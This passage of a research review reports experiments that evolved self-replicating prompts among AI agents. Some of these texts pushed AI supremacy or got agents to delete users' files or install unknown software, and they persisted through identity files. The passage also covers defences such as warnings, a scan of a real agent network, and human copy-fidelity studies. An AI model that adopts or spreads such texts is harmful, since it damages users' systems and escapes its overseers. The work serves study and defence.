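Each text promoted a cause. The benign causes were the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and global dominance by China, Germany or the United States, with a separate text for each country.

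At the end of a run, the agents received a notice that they were about to lose their context and had one last turn to write in their memory files. A language model graded each file from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocated the cause, and only a 3 counted as infection. This is a strict test of whether an agent adopted the cause, but an agent could score 3 without passing the text on.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first set of texts, and another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote them. The search program ran each text four times and used the other agents' average grade as the text's fitness, with a penalty for texts that closely resembled a better one. A search typically lasted nine generations. Four runs with five other agents give 20 grades per text, but agents in the same run influence one another, so these grades provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

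The benign texts generally spread on every model, except that DeepSeek V3.2 did not write the AI-welfare cause into its memory, apparently because it lacked the ability. The AI-supremacy text spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. These differences partly reflect how the researchers evolved the harmful texts. They used only Gemini 3 Flash, after every attempt on Haiku had failed, so they had not optimized the texts for Sonnet or GPT-5.4.

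In a second layout, the first agent could message only one other agent, which could message all the others. Far fewer agents adopted the texts, because most texts never spread beyond that second agent. The search had scored texts only in teams where the first agent could message every other agent, so a text could score highly without any recipient passing it on.

### A chain of agents that forget

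The other setting imitates a large, loose network in which agents meet only briefly. Each agent has its own computer environment with a memory file and an identity file. The identity file describes the agent's character and goals and goes into its system prompt at the start of every session. The design comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, then lose everything except their files.

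The researchers fixed the number of encounters at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents carrying the text, because if every carrier met several fresh agents, there would soon be too many to simulate. The infection rate, *p*, is the share of encounters that produce a new carrier. The number of carriers can keep growing only if each one meets more than 1/*p* fresh agents on average, which is more than two at a rate of 50% and more than 20 at 5%.

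Each search began with nine texts and ran for up to 14 generations. In every generation, the program kept three texts and had Kimi K2.5 write three new versions of each. It tested each text on a two-hop chain with three encounters per hop, so a full search covers about 126 texts and 750 encounters. The number of encounters is close to the 678 rollouts that GEPA needed to find its best prompt on IFBench, although a conversation between two agents takes much longer than answering one question. Kimi saw transcripts of the parent text's most successful chain, which is the same kind of evidence that GEPA's rewriting model had.

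Results varied so much that the program scored each text only on its best chain, which left a lot to luck. A text that infects 60% of the fresh agents it meets would get through both hops in 88% of tests, but one that infects only 30% would still do so in 43%. To filter out lucky texts, the researchers retested the promising ones over five hops, usually with 20 encounters at each, and counted a search as successful if it found a text that survived all five.

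Selection also favored high scores less strongly than keeping the best three of nine texts would have. The top scorer was chosen first, but for the other two, score and difference from the texts already chosen counted equally.

Besides the texts that promoted causes, the researchers evolved four texts, each meant to make agents take a different action: saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly tagging files in a code repository, deleting files from a user's home folder, or installing software from an unknown source. They obtained a version of each that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

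With these action texts, the infection rate fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Papadopoulos and colleagues also worked out which agent was responsible when an encounter failed:

| Agent that carried the text | Fresh agent infected | Carrier failed to spread it | Fresh agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
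| Later agent, text in its identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The first agent almost always tried to pass the text on. Later carriers often didn't, especially if they had saved the text somewhere other than the identity file. Even a word-for-word copy saved elsewhere might not work, because it wasn't in the agent's system prompt when the agent started up. About 88% of later carriers used the identity file, which puts the overall rate after the first hop at about 50%. At that rate, the number of carriers would double with every hop if each one met four fresh agents.

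### Which agents took up the texts?

The four models for which there are clear results in both settings rank differently in each:

| Model | AI-supremacy text in the coding team | Action texts in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

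Sonnet resisted most strongly. Even when the researchers put a text into the first agent's identity file, that agent removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its identity file was blank. Newer and larger models tended to be harder to infect, but GPT-5.4 was a clear exception, and ability alone did not predict resistance well.

Harmful content generally spread less than benign content. In the chain, the benign causes spread on Haiku and no harmful cause did. Among the action texts, however, one that led agents to delete a user's files did spread on Haiku. Another, meant to leak secrets, failed on Haiku in several searches and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The harmfulness of an action therefore only roughly predicts whether a search will find a text that spreads it.

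Infection also depended on an agent's situation. Agents with a blank identity file were easier to infect than those with the default one. Agents with coding tasks were harder to infect, mostly because carriers focused on their leftover project files and failed to pass the text on. Infection dropped substantially when the opening prompt described the encounter as part of a social network, because agents were then more suspicious of what they received. A population of busy, varied agents would probably spread these texts more slowly than the idle strangers in the chain.

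### Where the search found nothing

In the clearest failure, the researchers added a paragraph to the identity file warning the agent that self-spreading ideas were in circulation and telling it not to comply with them. This warning stopped the action texts completely. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its own file, so resistance could spread too.

A text evolved against unwarned agents might fail against warned ones only because it was never selected against them, so the researchers also ran the search against warned agents. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, none spread beyond one hop. Only one of the new cryptocurrency texts could spread at all, and it infected the first agent about 5% of the time. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a blank identity file and no warning, failed in the same way.

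Nearly every text failed in its first encounter, so the search had little to select among, as with Gao and colleagues' prompts for hard mathematics problems. The program gave partial credit for attempts to spread a text, but those attempts depend on the carrier and give little information about how to persuade a warned agent.

The failed attempts also tested only the kind of text that Kimi K2.5 writes. If 150 independent texts had all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 2%. But most of these texts descended from a few parents, so the true rate could be higher. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would matter in a network that produced millions of altered copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a cleverer method might get past the warning, but they expect that small changes to the warning would then stop it.

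The search also failed on a simulated social network. The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had six agents fill it with posts. A fresh agent then logged in and found the text being tested in the newest post. If it saved the text in its files, the researchers erased its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let it log in again. Any post it then wrote to spread the text became the starting post for the next agent.

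Extensive searches on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found posts that infected the first agent, but none that led to a second infection. This was true even when the text was harmless and the agents had blank identity files. The infected agents wrote new posts, but mixed the message with the philosophical talk that filled the site. Agents were hard to infect through a post, so almost any change to a working post made it stop working.

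The simulation may explain part of the failure. Each time an agent returned, it saw the same few names, so it may have had little reason to post the message to an audience that had already read it. On the other hand, the test post was always at the top of the page, which would not be guaranteed on a real network.

The researchers had more success, though still moderate, when an ordinary computer script put the text into the agent's files instead of the agent doing it. These posts got through one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, but did not work on Haiku. The researchers did not test a second hop, but each new carrier would start with exactly the same text as the first.

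The design of the search also mattered. The main program could not find a file-deletion text that spread on Haiku. A simpler procedure found one by having Claude Code, a coding agent, read the transcripts and revise one text at a time, without a population. Claude Code ran on a stronger model than Kimi, so the model, the procedure or both may explain the success. Either way, the result fits the evidence from prompt optimization that informed rewriting can help more than a larger pool of candidates.

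### Why the search favoured exact copies

In some chains, a text kept spreading after it had lost most of its original message. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this loss over up to ten hops by asking each infected agent questions designed to draw out the cause and grading its answers from 0 to 2.

The coding team's texts show that these grades have little to do with the infection rate. When the researchers moved those six texts to the chain without changing them, the AI-supremacy and German texts failed to infect the first agent, and the whale text rarely got past a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, although nobody had evolved them to survive a loss of context, but the agents at the end of those chains showed only faint signs of the original cause.

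Agents rephrased the messages and also blended them with the default identity file, which they often avoided overwriting. For example, a message about AI supremacy came to include the default file's advice to be resourceful and direct. Rephrasing and blending are both forms of transmission bias, and neither reduces a message's fitness as long as the part that gets it passed on survives.

The researchers therefore evolved new texts in the chain itself and scored a text highly only if it both spread and kept its cause. The search produced texts that called for their own exact reproduction, in whole or in part. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to quines, computer programs whose output is their own source code.

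Copying fidelity explains why this paid off. If each hop keeps the working part of a text with probability *Q*, the chance that a line of copies is still intact after *n* hops is *Q*ⁿ:

| Fidelity per hop | Intact after 2 hops | After 5 hops | After 10 hops | After 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A text that agents paraphrase loosely, as in the top row, already loses a third of its lines within the two hops the search tested. Texts that agents copied word for word therefore had an advantage, even if they were no more persuasive. Faithful copying also helps a text stay above the error threshold.

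The same table may explain why many evolved texts scored well in the search but lost their cause over longer chains. A two-hop test hardly distinguishes 95% fidelity from 99%, because 90% of lines survive at the lower fidelity and 98% at the higher. After 20 hops, 36% and 82% survive. The search selected for enough fidelity to pass its own short test, and some texts had too little for longer chains.

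Exact copying scored well under the researchers' rule, but it might not evolve among agents that pass texts on by themselves. Without that rule, selection preserves only the features of a text that make agents pass it on, so a text someone starts to promote a cause may spread for months and end up promoting something else.

### Twenty hops without a search program

To test undirected selection, the researchers started with the four evolved action texts and ran them through 20 hops, with 20 encounters at each hop. Between hops they deleted everything except the identity file, so that they had only one file to compare. They call this setup very artificial. No program rewrote or ranked the texts, but an agent that altered the text and still infected others started a new variant.

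All four texts were still spreading at hop 20. To see how far each had changed, the researchers measured what share of a surviving text's short word sequences also appeared in the original. Altered versions of the file-deletion and file-tagging texts soon died out, and most of the survivors were identical to the originals. The software-installation text settled into a form that kept only part of the original. The cryptocurrency text split into two groups, one that gradually moved away from the original and another that no longer resembled it.

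The researchers then tested each surviving variant in 50 new one-hop encounters. Some variants of the cryptocurrency and software-installation texts infected more agents than their ancestors had. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that selection can improve such texts even at this small scale.

If that is right, it is the most direct evidence so far that prompts can adapt without anyone steering them. The two texts that improved also changed the most, as one would expect if selection can't act on exact copies. Some surviving versions of the cryptocurrency text included an invitation for later agents to alter it, which the researchers suggest may have helped by producing more variants.

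But these gains call for caution, because they appear only in a chart and 50 encounters per variant is a small test. If the original infects 25 of 50 agents, a variant has to infect about 35, or 20 percentage points more, for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a variant that truly is 20 points better would reach that threshold only about half the time.

Testing several variants makes a lucky result more likely. If five variants are all as infectious as the original, at 50%, at least one will appear 20 points better in about 9% of experiments. Picking the best variant also exaggerates its lead, since the highest of five equal variants would score about eight points above its true rate on average.

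Smaller improvements could go undetected. A variant that infects 60% of agents instead of 50% leaves 20% more copies at each hop. If it started as one of ten variants in circulation, it would take about 12 hops to make up half of all copies, well within the length of the experiment. But the retest would miss an advantage of that size more than 80% of the time.

Chance also strongly influenced which variants survived. If about half of the 20 encounters succeeded at each hop, only about ten agents carried the text at a time. A new variant with no advantage would then have about a 10% chance of eventually replacing all the others. Surviving to hop 20 is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, which is why the retest matters.

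The design also cannot separate selection from transmission bias, because there were no comparison chains in which every version continued. Agents' edits might have made a text more acceptable to other agents of the same kind even if no variant outcompeted another.

The result is also harder to interpret because the search had already optimized the starting texts for spread. Any further gain is therefore more impressive, since the easy improvements should have been gone, although a search that tests each text on six encounters may well miss some. But the experiment shows nothing about prompts that nobody designed to spread. All four texts infected about half the agents they met from the start, whereas an ordinary prompt might die out before selection had any variants to work on.

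The two halves of the study used similar amounts of testing, with about 750 encounters over 14 generations for a full search and 400 for a 20-hop chain. But their improvement per encounter can't be compared, because the search started from first drafts and the chains started from the search's finished texts. The search produced texts that spread where earlier drafts had not. The clearest result from the chains was that texts that were already good mostly remained so.

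### Where the recurring themes come from

Many of the evolved texts shared a peculiar style, whatever their cause or action. They mentioned resonance and echoes, set out protocols, and described the agent as a node in a network or as something that had to persist. This style may not have come from selection, because a single model wrote nearly all the versions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by having Kimi K2.5 write ten new drafts for each text in the study, with no selection at all. They did so once with the instructions from the search and once with reworded instructions, which left out phrases that might suggest the themes. Claude then checked which themes appeared in the drafts and in texts that had scored well after evolution:

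| Theme | Drafts, reworded instructions | Drafts, original instructions | Evolved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction nodes and alignment | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

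Most of the shared style was present before selection began, because no theme is much more common in the evolved texts than in drafts written from the same instructions. Three themes are slightly more common and two are slightly less common. Only the theme of a coming unity changed greatly, falling from 50% to 14%. The instructions also affected the themes, since consciousness and persistence appeared in almost twice as many drafts when the instructions mentioned agents losing their context.

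Other models also write in this style. The researchers asked six models for such texts, and five used most of the themes. Language about nodes and alignment, for instance, appeared in 47% to 96% of those five models' drafts. It appeared in 12% of drafts by the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers do not know why.

A theme can come from the rewriting model and still help a text spread. When the researchers had a model remove the themes from texts that promoted causes, the rewrites generally spread less well than the originals, especially the harmful ones. Rewrites that kept some of the themes also spread less well, though the drop was usually smaller, so part of the loss came from the rewriting itself. One text without its themes, on American dominance, spread better than its original. Searches that forbade the themes still found texts that spread. For the action texts, removing the themes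 made little consistent difference.

An experiment on the models' internal activity tentatively supports a small effect. The researchers compared activity while models responded to texts with the themes and to plain texts with the same purpose. They then added the difference to the activity of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B, each of which had some harmless passion such as a love of books. Both models messaged other agents more often. The models might associate the themes with sharing, but the themed texts may also have urged spread more strongly, which would have the same effect.

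Lopez noticed similar themes in the seeds that people share, but this resemblance alone is poor evidence that the seeds evolved towards a style that works. A model asked to write a text that spreads will often use that style on its first attempt.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated testing had found self-replicating text in simulated agent environments, with no effects outside the simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Researchers could look for such text on Moltbook, a live network that had tens of thousands of agents at its peak.

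Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026. They first removed a long spam campaign for a cryptocurrency token, which halved the number of posts. Searching for phrases about self-propagation left about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these as real attempts to spread something like a mind virus, and only about 400 accounts had written them.

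The researchers then looked for signs that other agents had passed the texts on. They searched for posts that shared links, unusual names or ten-word sequences, or that had a similar overall meaning. In nearly all of the several clusters that at first looked like successful spread, one account or a handful had written most of the posts.

The largest cluster came from a campaign to make agents post in a particular section of the site and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posted at such regular and similar intervals that one person probably controlled them all. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they soon stopped posting when the seven accounts stopped, so the text had spread at most one step beyond them. In terms of the chain experiments, each carrier outside the seven accounts produced fewer than one new carrier on average.

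A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but other agents stayed active briefly after that account slowed down. The religion had also become popular with people online, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners were interested. Some posts included a command that installed the religion's teachings in an agent's files, but agents other than the main account wrote fewer than ten of these.

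This analysis could miss some kinds of spread because it began with posts that explicitly called for repetition or for changes to an agent's files. It would have missed a text that agents repeated just because they liked it, or one that lost its explicit instructions as agents reworded it. The data also did not include private messages. The search is still evidence against a large outbreak like those the laboratory texts produced, since those texts depended on explicit instructions to copy them, and agents that copied them exactly would have left thousands of matching posts.

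## How faithfully and how selectively do people copy text?

People who copy and paste a text mostly keep it intact. How often they copy it seems to depend more on who posted it and what others have already chosen than on its content. The studies behind these findings looked at status updates, chain letters, links and songs, and most predate chatbots. They provide the estimates of human copying fidelity, noise and strength of selection needed to compare people with a search program.

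### Copy and paste on Facebook

Before Facebook had a Share button, users who wanted to repost a friend's status update had to paste it into their own. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced such updates from April 2009 to October 2011. It sorted them into 4,087 "memes", each a family of variants of one message, with more than 460 million copies in total. Every meme had at least one variant with 100 or more copies, so the data leave out messages that failed early.

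For each post, the researchers looked for the closest wording among earlier posts by the user's friends. They counted a post as an exact copy if the wording was identical and as a mutation if it wasn't. Their main example begins "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asks readers who agree to post it as their status for the rest of the day. Of its copies, 89% were exact and 11% contained a new edit. The true edit rate may be somewhat higher, because matching each post to the most similar earlier one keeps the count low.

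Many of these edits left the message working. Some users added "thinks that" at the start so the sentence followed on from their name, and that version reached 60,000 copies. Others changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours". The share of copies that kept the working part was therefore probably well above 89%. Even if every edit had stopped the message from working, a version that people copied 12.4% more often than its rivals would have stayed above the error threshold (1/0.89 is about 1.124).

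Only a handful of memes changed in more than half of their copies, and these included instructions for readers to change the text, for instance by adding their place of birth.

Edits were most common at the start and end of a text. On average, a four-word sequence from the middle of a meme's most popular variant also appeared in 70% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four. Users probably missed the start or end when selecting the text, or typed something before or after it. Copying would therefore be more likely to damage a prompt's key instruction if it were in the last line than if it were in the middle.

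In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a search that rewarded texts for keeping their message produced texts that included instructions to copy them exactly. On Facebook, by contrast, the mutation rates of memes stayed constant over time, people edited popular variants as readily as unpopular ones, and memes with low mutation rates did not gain noticeably more copies. Pasting may already have been so accurate that greater accuracy brought little advantage.

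*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) argues that copying and pasting no longer makes sense on networks with a Share button. This argument is weaker for prompts, since a user generally has to paste a prompt into a chat to use it.

### Chain letters

Chain letters have been copied over many more generations. *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) studies 33 versions of one letter that circulated on paper between 1980 and 1995. The letter was about 2,000 characters long, and it promised good luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who didn't. Nearly all the versions were photocopies of typed pages. Bennett and colleagues infer that people photocopied a letter until the copies were barely legible, and then somebody retyped it and introduced new errors.

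The versions had 15 different titles and 25 different names for the letter's original author. Unfamiliar names changed most, because nothing in their meaning helped a typist notice a mistake. The kinds of misfortune that befell people who broke the chain changed less, and the parts the letter needed in order to spread did not change.

That last result could arise even if people typed those parts no more carefully than the rest. A letter that lost its instruction to send copies would soon have stopped circulating and probably never have reached a collector. Surviving copies therefore make copying look more faithful than it was.

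Some copiers also seem to have repaired the text. In older versions, a general "lost his life" but received some money before "his death". In later ones he "lost his wife", and the money came before "her death". Someone had misread "life" as "wife", and whoever changed the pronoun kept the story coherent. Such repairs let a text survive less faithful copying.

People can forward an email with little typing. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, reconstructed the path of an email petition against the Iraq war that circulated in 2002 and 2003. Each recipient was supposed to add their name and forward the email to friends, so every copy recorded the route it had taken. The researchers used 637 copies posted on public mailing lists to build a family tree of 18,119 signatories, in which the median signatory was 288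 steps from the start.

If each step had carried an 11% risk of fatal damage, practically no chain could have lasted 288 steps. For half of all chains to survive that many, each step would have to leave the text intact about 99.8% of the time. Either people copied the part of the petition that asked for signatures nearly that reliably, or recipients didn't pass on damaged copies.

The lists of names accumulated errors. In some copies, blocks of up to 20 names appeared twice or groups of names changed places, and a few people replaced names with those of politicians. Still, damage to the lists seems to have been uncommon, since 483 of the 19,784 links between successive names were inconsistent with a single tree. This is not an error rate per copy, because one rearranged block can produce several bad links and many copies share the same stretch of the list.

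The petition also gives a rough generation time. If a chain of 288 steps fitted within those two calendar years, each step took at most two and a half days on average. A chain that long requires a few people at each stage to pass the text on promptly, even if most recipients delete it.

### Retelling from memory

People who retell a prompt from memory hardly ever reproduce it exactly, so the share of details that survive each retelling is a more useful measure than the share of exact copies. The closest figure comes from AI agents, not people. The agents that passed on Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article lost about two thirds of its details in 20 passes, an average of roughly 5% of the remaining details per pass. When people pasted the 35-word Facebook message, they edited 11% of the copies, or about one copy for every 300 words pasted.

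The comparison is crude, because details and words are different units and the agents were instructed to pass on only the important parts. But the agents had the text in front of them, so someone retelling a prompt from memory a week later probably loses even more.

### Which wording do people copy more?

Most edits on Facebook seem to have had little effect on how often people copied a text. Adamic and colleagues compared the memes with a model called the Yule process, in which every copy is equally likely to be copied next and a fixed share of copies, *μ*, contain an edit. Variants still become very unequal in this model, because early ones have longer to multiply. The inequality can be summarized by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all variants are equally common and approaches 1 if one of them has nearly all the copies. For small *μ*, the model gives

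*G* = (1 − *μ*) / (1 + *μ*)

or 0.80 for a mutation rate of 11%. Among 876 memes that spread mainly between friends, the real inequality followed the mutation rate closely, with a correlation of −0.97. A variant with a thousand times as many copies as another may therefore owe them entirely to an early start. However, many processes produce similar distributions, so the fit leaves room for some selection.

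Certain phrases did go with more copying. Adamic and colleagues compared variants that contained a given four-word sequence with variants of the same meme that did not:

| Phrase | Average copies, relative to variants without it |
|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 times |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 times |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 times |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 times |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 times |
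| Facebook's own button labels, pasted by accident | about 0.25 times |

Variants with a challenge like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will" also did well, averaging 11 copies against 7 for variants in general. Successful phrases moved between memes. In 102 of the 144 memes where the "won't ... will" pattern appeared, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had.

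These ratios probably overstate the effect of the wording. The researchers listed the phrases with the highest ratios, which favours lucky ones. A phrase that happened to be in an early variant would also look advantageous for that reason alone. And the ratios compare total copies, not copies per generation. An advantage of 3.5% per generation doubles the number of copies after 20 generations, so "if you love your" may have given a text a much smaller advantage per generation than the table suggests.

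People also rewrote the health-care message for different audiences. Adamic and colleagues scored the politics of the users who posted each version from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was −0.87 for versions about health care, 0.22 for a joke about people who can't afford beer, and 0.97 for a complaint about taxes. Selection alone did not spread the message to people the original didn't appeal to, since somebody first had to write a version that suited conservatives. The new versions also depended on the old one. Among users who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93% had a friend who had already posted a health-care version.

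### How much does success depend on quality?

On a real forum, each prompt has only one history, so nobody can check whether a popular prompt would have succeeded a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

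A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so large differences between worlds had to come from chance and from people following one another.

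Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in random order, and participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. The second version listed the most downloaded songs at the top, as many forums do with posts, and the chances were nearly 50% for the most popular song and 5% for an average one. The median participant in both versions listened to just one song.

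Showing the download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. The Gini coefficient for downloads was 0.24 and 0.19 among participants who chose independently, 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with random order, and 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight with the sorted list. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

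Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, estimated how well a song's appeal could predict its success. They measured error by adding up the differences between each song's predicted and actual share of downloads, for a total between 0 and 2. For the sorted list, predicting an equal share for every song gave an error of 0.77. Predicting from each song's appeal lowered the error to 0.65, a reduction of only 16%.

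Part of the remaining error comes from the small number of downloads. Each world had only about 1,000, or 21 per song, which would produce an error of about 0.2 even if everyone had chosen independently. Most of the 0.65 is still due to social influence and to differences in how the site presented the songs.

Salganik and Watts also repeated the sorted version with 2,930 new participants, who were older and more international. Appeal was more informative for this group, reducing the error by 38%. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which Salganik and Watts suspect made appealing songs less likely to go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, quality should matter more in a forum where users try several prompts than in one where they take the top one.

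A song's success in one population was almost useless for predicting its success in the other. Using it reduced the prediction error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. The two populations had somewhat different tastes, so luck was only part of the reason.

### How predictable is sharing?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get, using information available before it was posted. They studied 852 million tweets from February 2015 that contained links, and measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in retweets that a model explains.

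| Information used | *R*² |
|---|---|
| The link's topic, website and past success | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the account, such as its number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| All of the above and the account's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The account's past success alone was nearly as good a predictor as all the factors combined. An earlier study that Martin and colleagues cite had explained about a third of the variation, so better data and models helped, but more than half remained unexplained.

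The figure for links is more informative than the low score for topic and website, which might only mean that these are crude descriptions of content. For links, the model was also given the number of retweets that earlier tweets of the *same link* had received. This added little to its predictions, so the same content evidently did very differently when different people tweeted it.

Martin and colleagues also simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network of 7 million users to see whether perfect information would improve predictions of how far posts spread. They set the average number of new copies per copy at 0.2 to 0.3, which matched the real average size of a cascade. When all posts were equally appealing, predicting spread from who started each post gave an *R*² of about 0.93. But when appeal varied by just 15% around an average of 0.2, *R*² fell to 0.60, even though the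 predictions used every post's exact appeal. More appealing posts sometimes spread very far, and how far was largely a matter of chance.

### Why this weakens selection

A copied post keeps the text but not the original poster's followers, which lowers the heritability in the breeder's equation. On Twitter, most of what Martin and colleagues could predict came from the account, and less than 5% of the variation came from the content. If people picked links whose tweets got 100 more retweets than average and posted them from their own accounts, these figures imply that the new tweets would beat the average by fewer than five retweets.

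Heritability among variants of a single prompt could be even lower, since they differ less than links to unrelated articles do. On the other hand, *R*² gives great weight to a few enormous cascades, and a prompt's content may matter more to someone who has to use it than a link's content matters to someone who only has to share it.

In Music Lab, popularity weakened selection by influencing which songs people tried. When songs were sorted by popularity, participants were about ten times as likely to listen to the top song as to one in the middle. A song in the middle would therefore have needed to be about ten times as likely to be downloaded after each listen to get as many downloads as the top song.

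Following the crowd mainly makes the outcome in any one community unreliable. When Salganik and Watts averaged the results of all eight worlds, more appealing songs did clearly better, and with the sorted list the most appealing ones gained disproportionately. Following the crowd can thus amplify selection on average and still leave many communities with a mediocre winner. Similarly, copied prompts might adapt quite reliably across a large number of separate forums, even though the most popular prompt in one forum may not be especially good at spreading.

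### Using human taste as a fitness score

Human choice can also drive a controlled search. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, an experiment that evolved a population of 100 short loops of sound for 2,513 generations. Almost 7,000 people rated loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", according to New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*. The program removed loops with low ratings, and combined and randomly altered those with high ratings to make new ones. Raters did not see one another's scores, so they were not subject to the social influence present in Music Lab.

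The loops improved quickly at first. Science News' *The descent of music* reports that they had chords and rhythm by 500 generations. After that, progress slowed to a plateau that lasted for most of the run.

Using Price's equation, MacCallum and colleagues found that the plateau came mostly from less faithful copying, and much less from listeners running out of loops to prefer. Science Illustrated's *The evolution of music* explains that new loops were less well liked than their parents, so losses in copying cancelled the gains from selection. This is probably because a random change is more likely to spoil a tune than to make noise worse.

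This plateau may not carry over to prompts. The review *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a commentary on DarwinTunes arguing that real music changes more through guided transformation than random mutation. Composers know what they are trying to achieve, and so do many people who edit prompts. EvoPrompt and GEPA also keep a good parent prompt when a rewrite fails.

Human ratings are slow to collect. According to MacCallum, the experiment took ten and a half days of human listening time. If that covers the whole run, each generation took only about six minutes of listening, not much more than a careful user might spend trying out a few prompts. The experiment took so long mainly because it ran for so many generations, and informed rewriting might have reduced that number considerably.

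### Optimizing messages for an audience

Researchers can use language models in place of human raters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 different characters. Training changed the models' parameters, not their prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast prompt search works. It does show how selection for an audience's approval can change a text.

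For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and the simulated audience picked one. In the simpler method, the model then learned to imitate the winners. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the comments of each audience member. With 1,024 products, candidates or stories per task and 20 audience members, one round of training used about 20,000 simulated judgements. Text feedback gave these results:

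| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"False claims" here means misrepresentation of a product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. GPT-4o counted them, and El and Zou checked its accuracy with human evaluators. They also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Both increased for both models, despite instructions to stay truthful and keep to the facts provided.

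Some of these increases are very small. Llama's sales pitches included about three more misleading messages among 1,024, which chance could easily produce. The increase in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, so greater appeal does not always reduce accuracy. The paper's headline figures for sales and elections are also misleading, because they combine a gain from one training run with a side effect from another.

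El and Zou tested one of the gains on real people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it in 55.9% of cases, so the simulation predicted human taste well, at least on this task. El and Zou report no such check for election messages or social media posts.

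Selection can act on a preference of this size. Suppose each person in a large community sees two texts at random and passes on the one they prefer. If a text wins 56.2% of its comparisons with a rival, its share of copies would grow by about 12% per round while it is rare, and would rise from 1% to half in about 39 rounds. On a forum where popularity decides what people see, this rise would probably take longer and might never happen.

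### Measured values

| Quantity | Value or range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies when people paste a text | 89% for one message, below 50% for a few that ask for edits | Adamic and colleagues |
| Fidelity needed for half of all chains to survive 288 steps | about 99.8% per step | Calculated from Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg |
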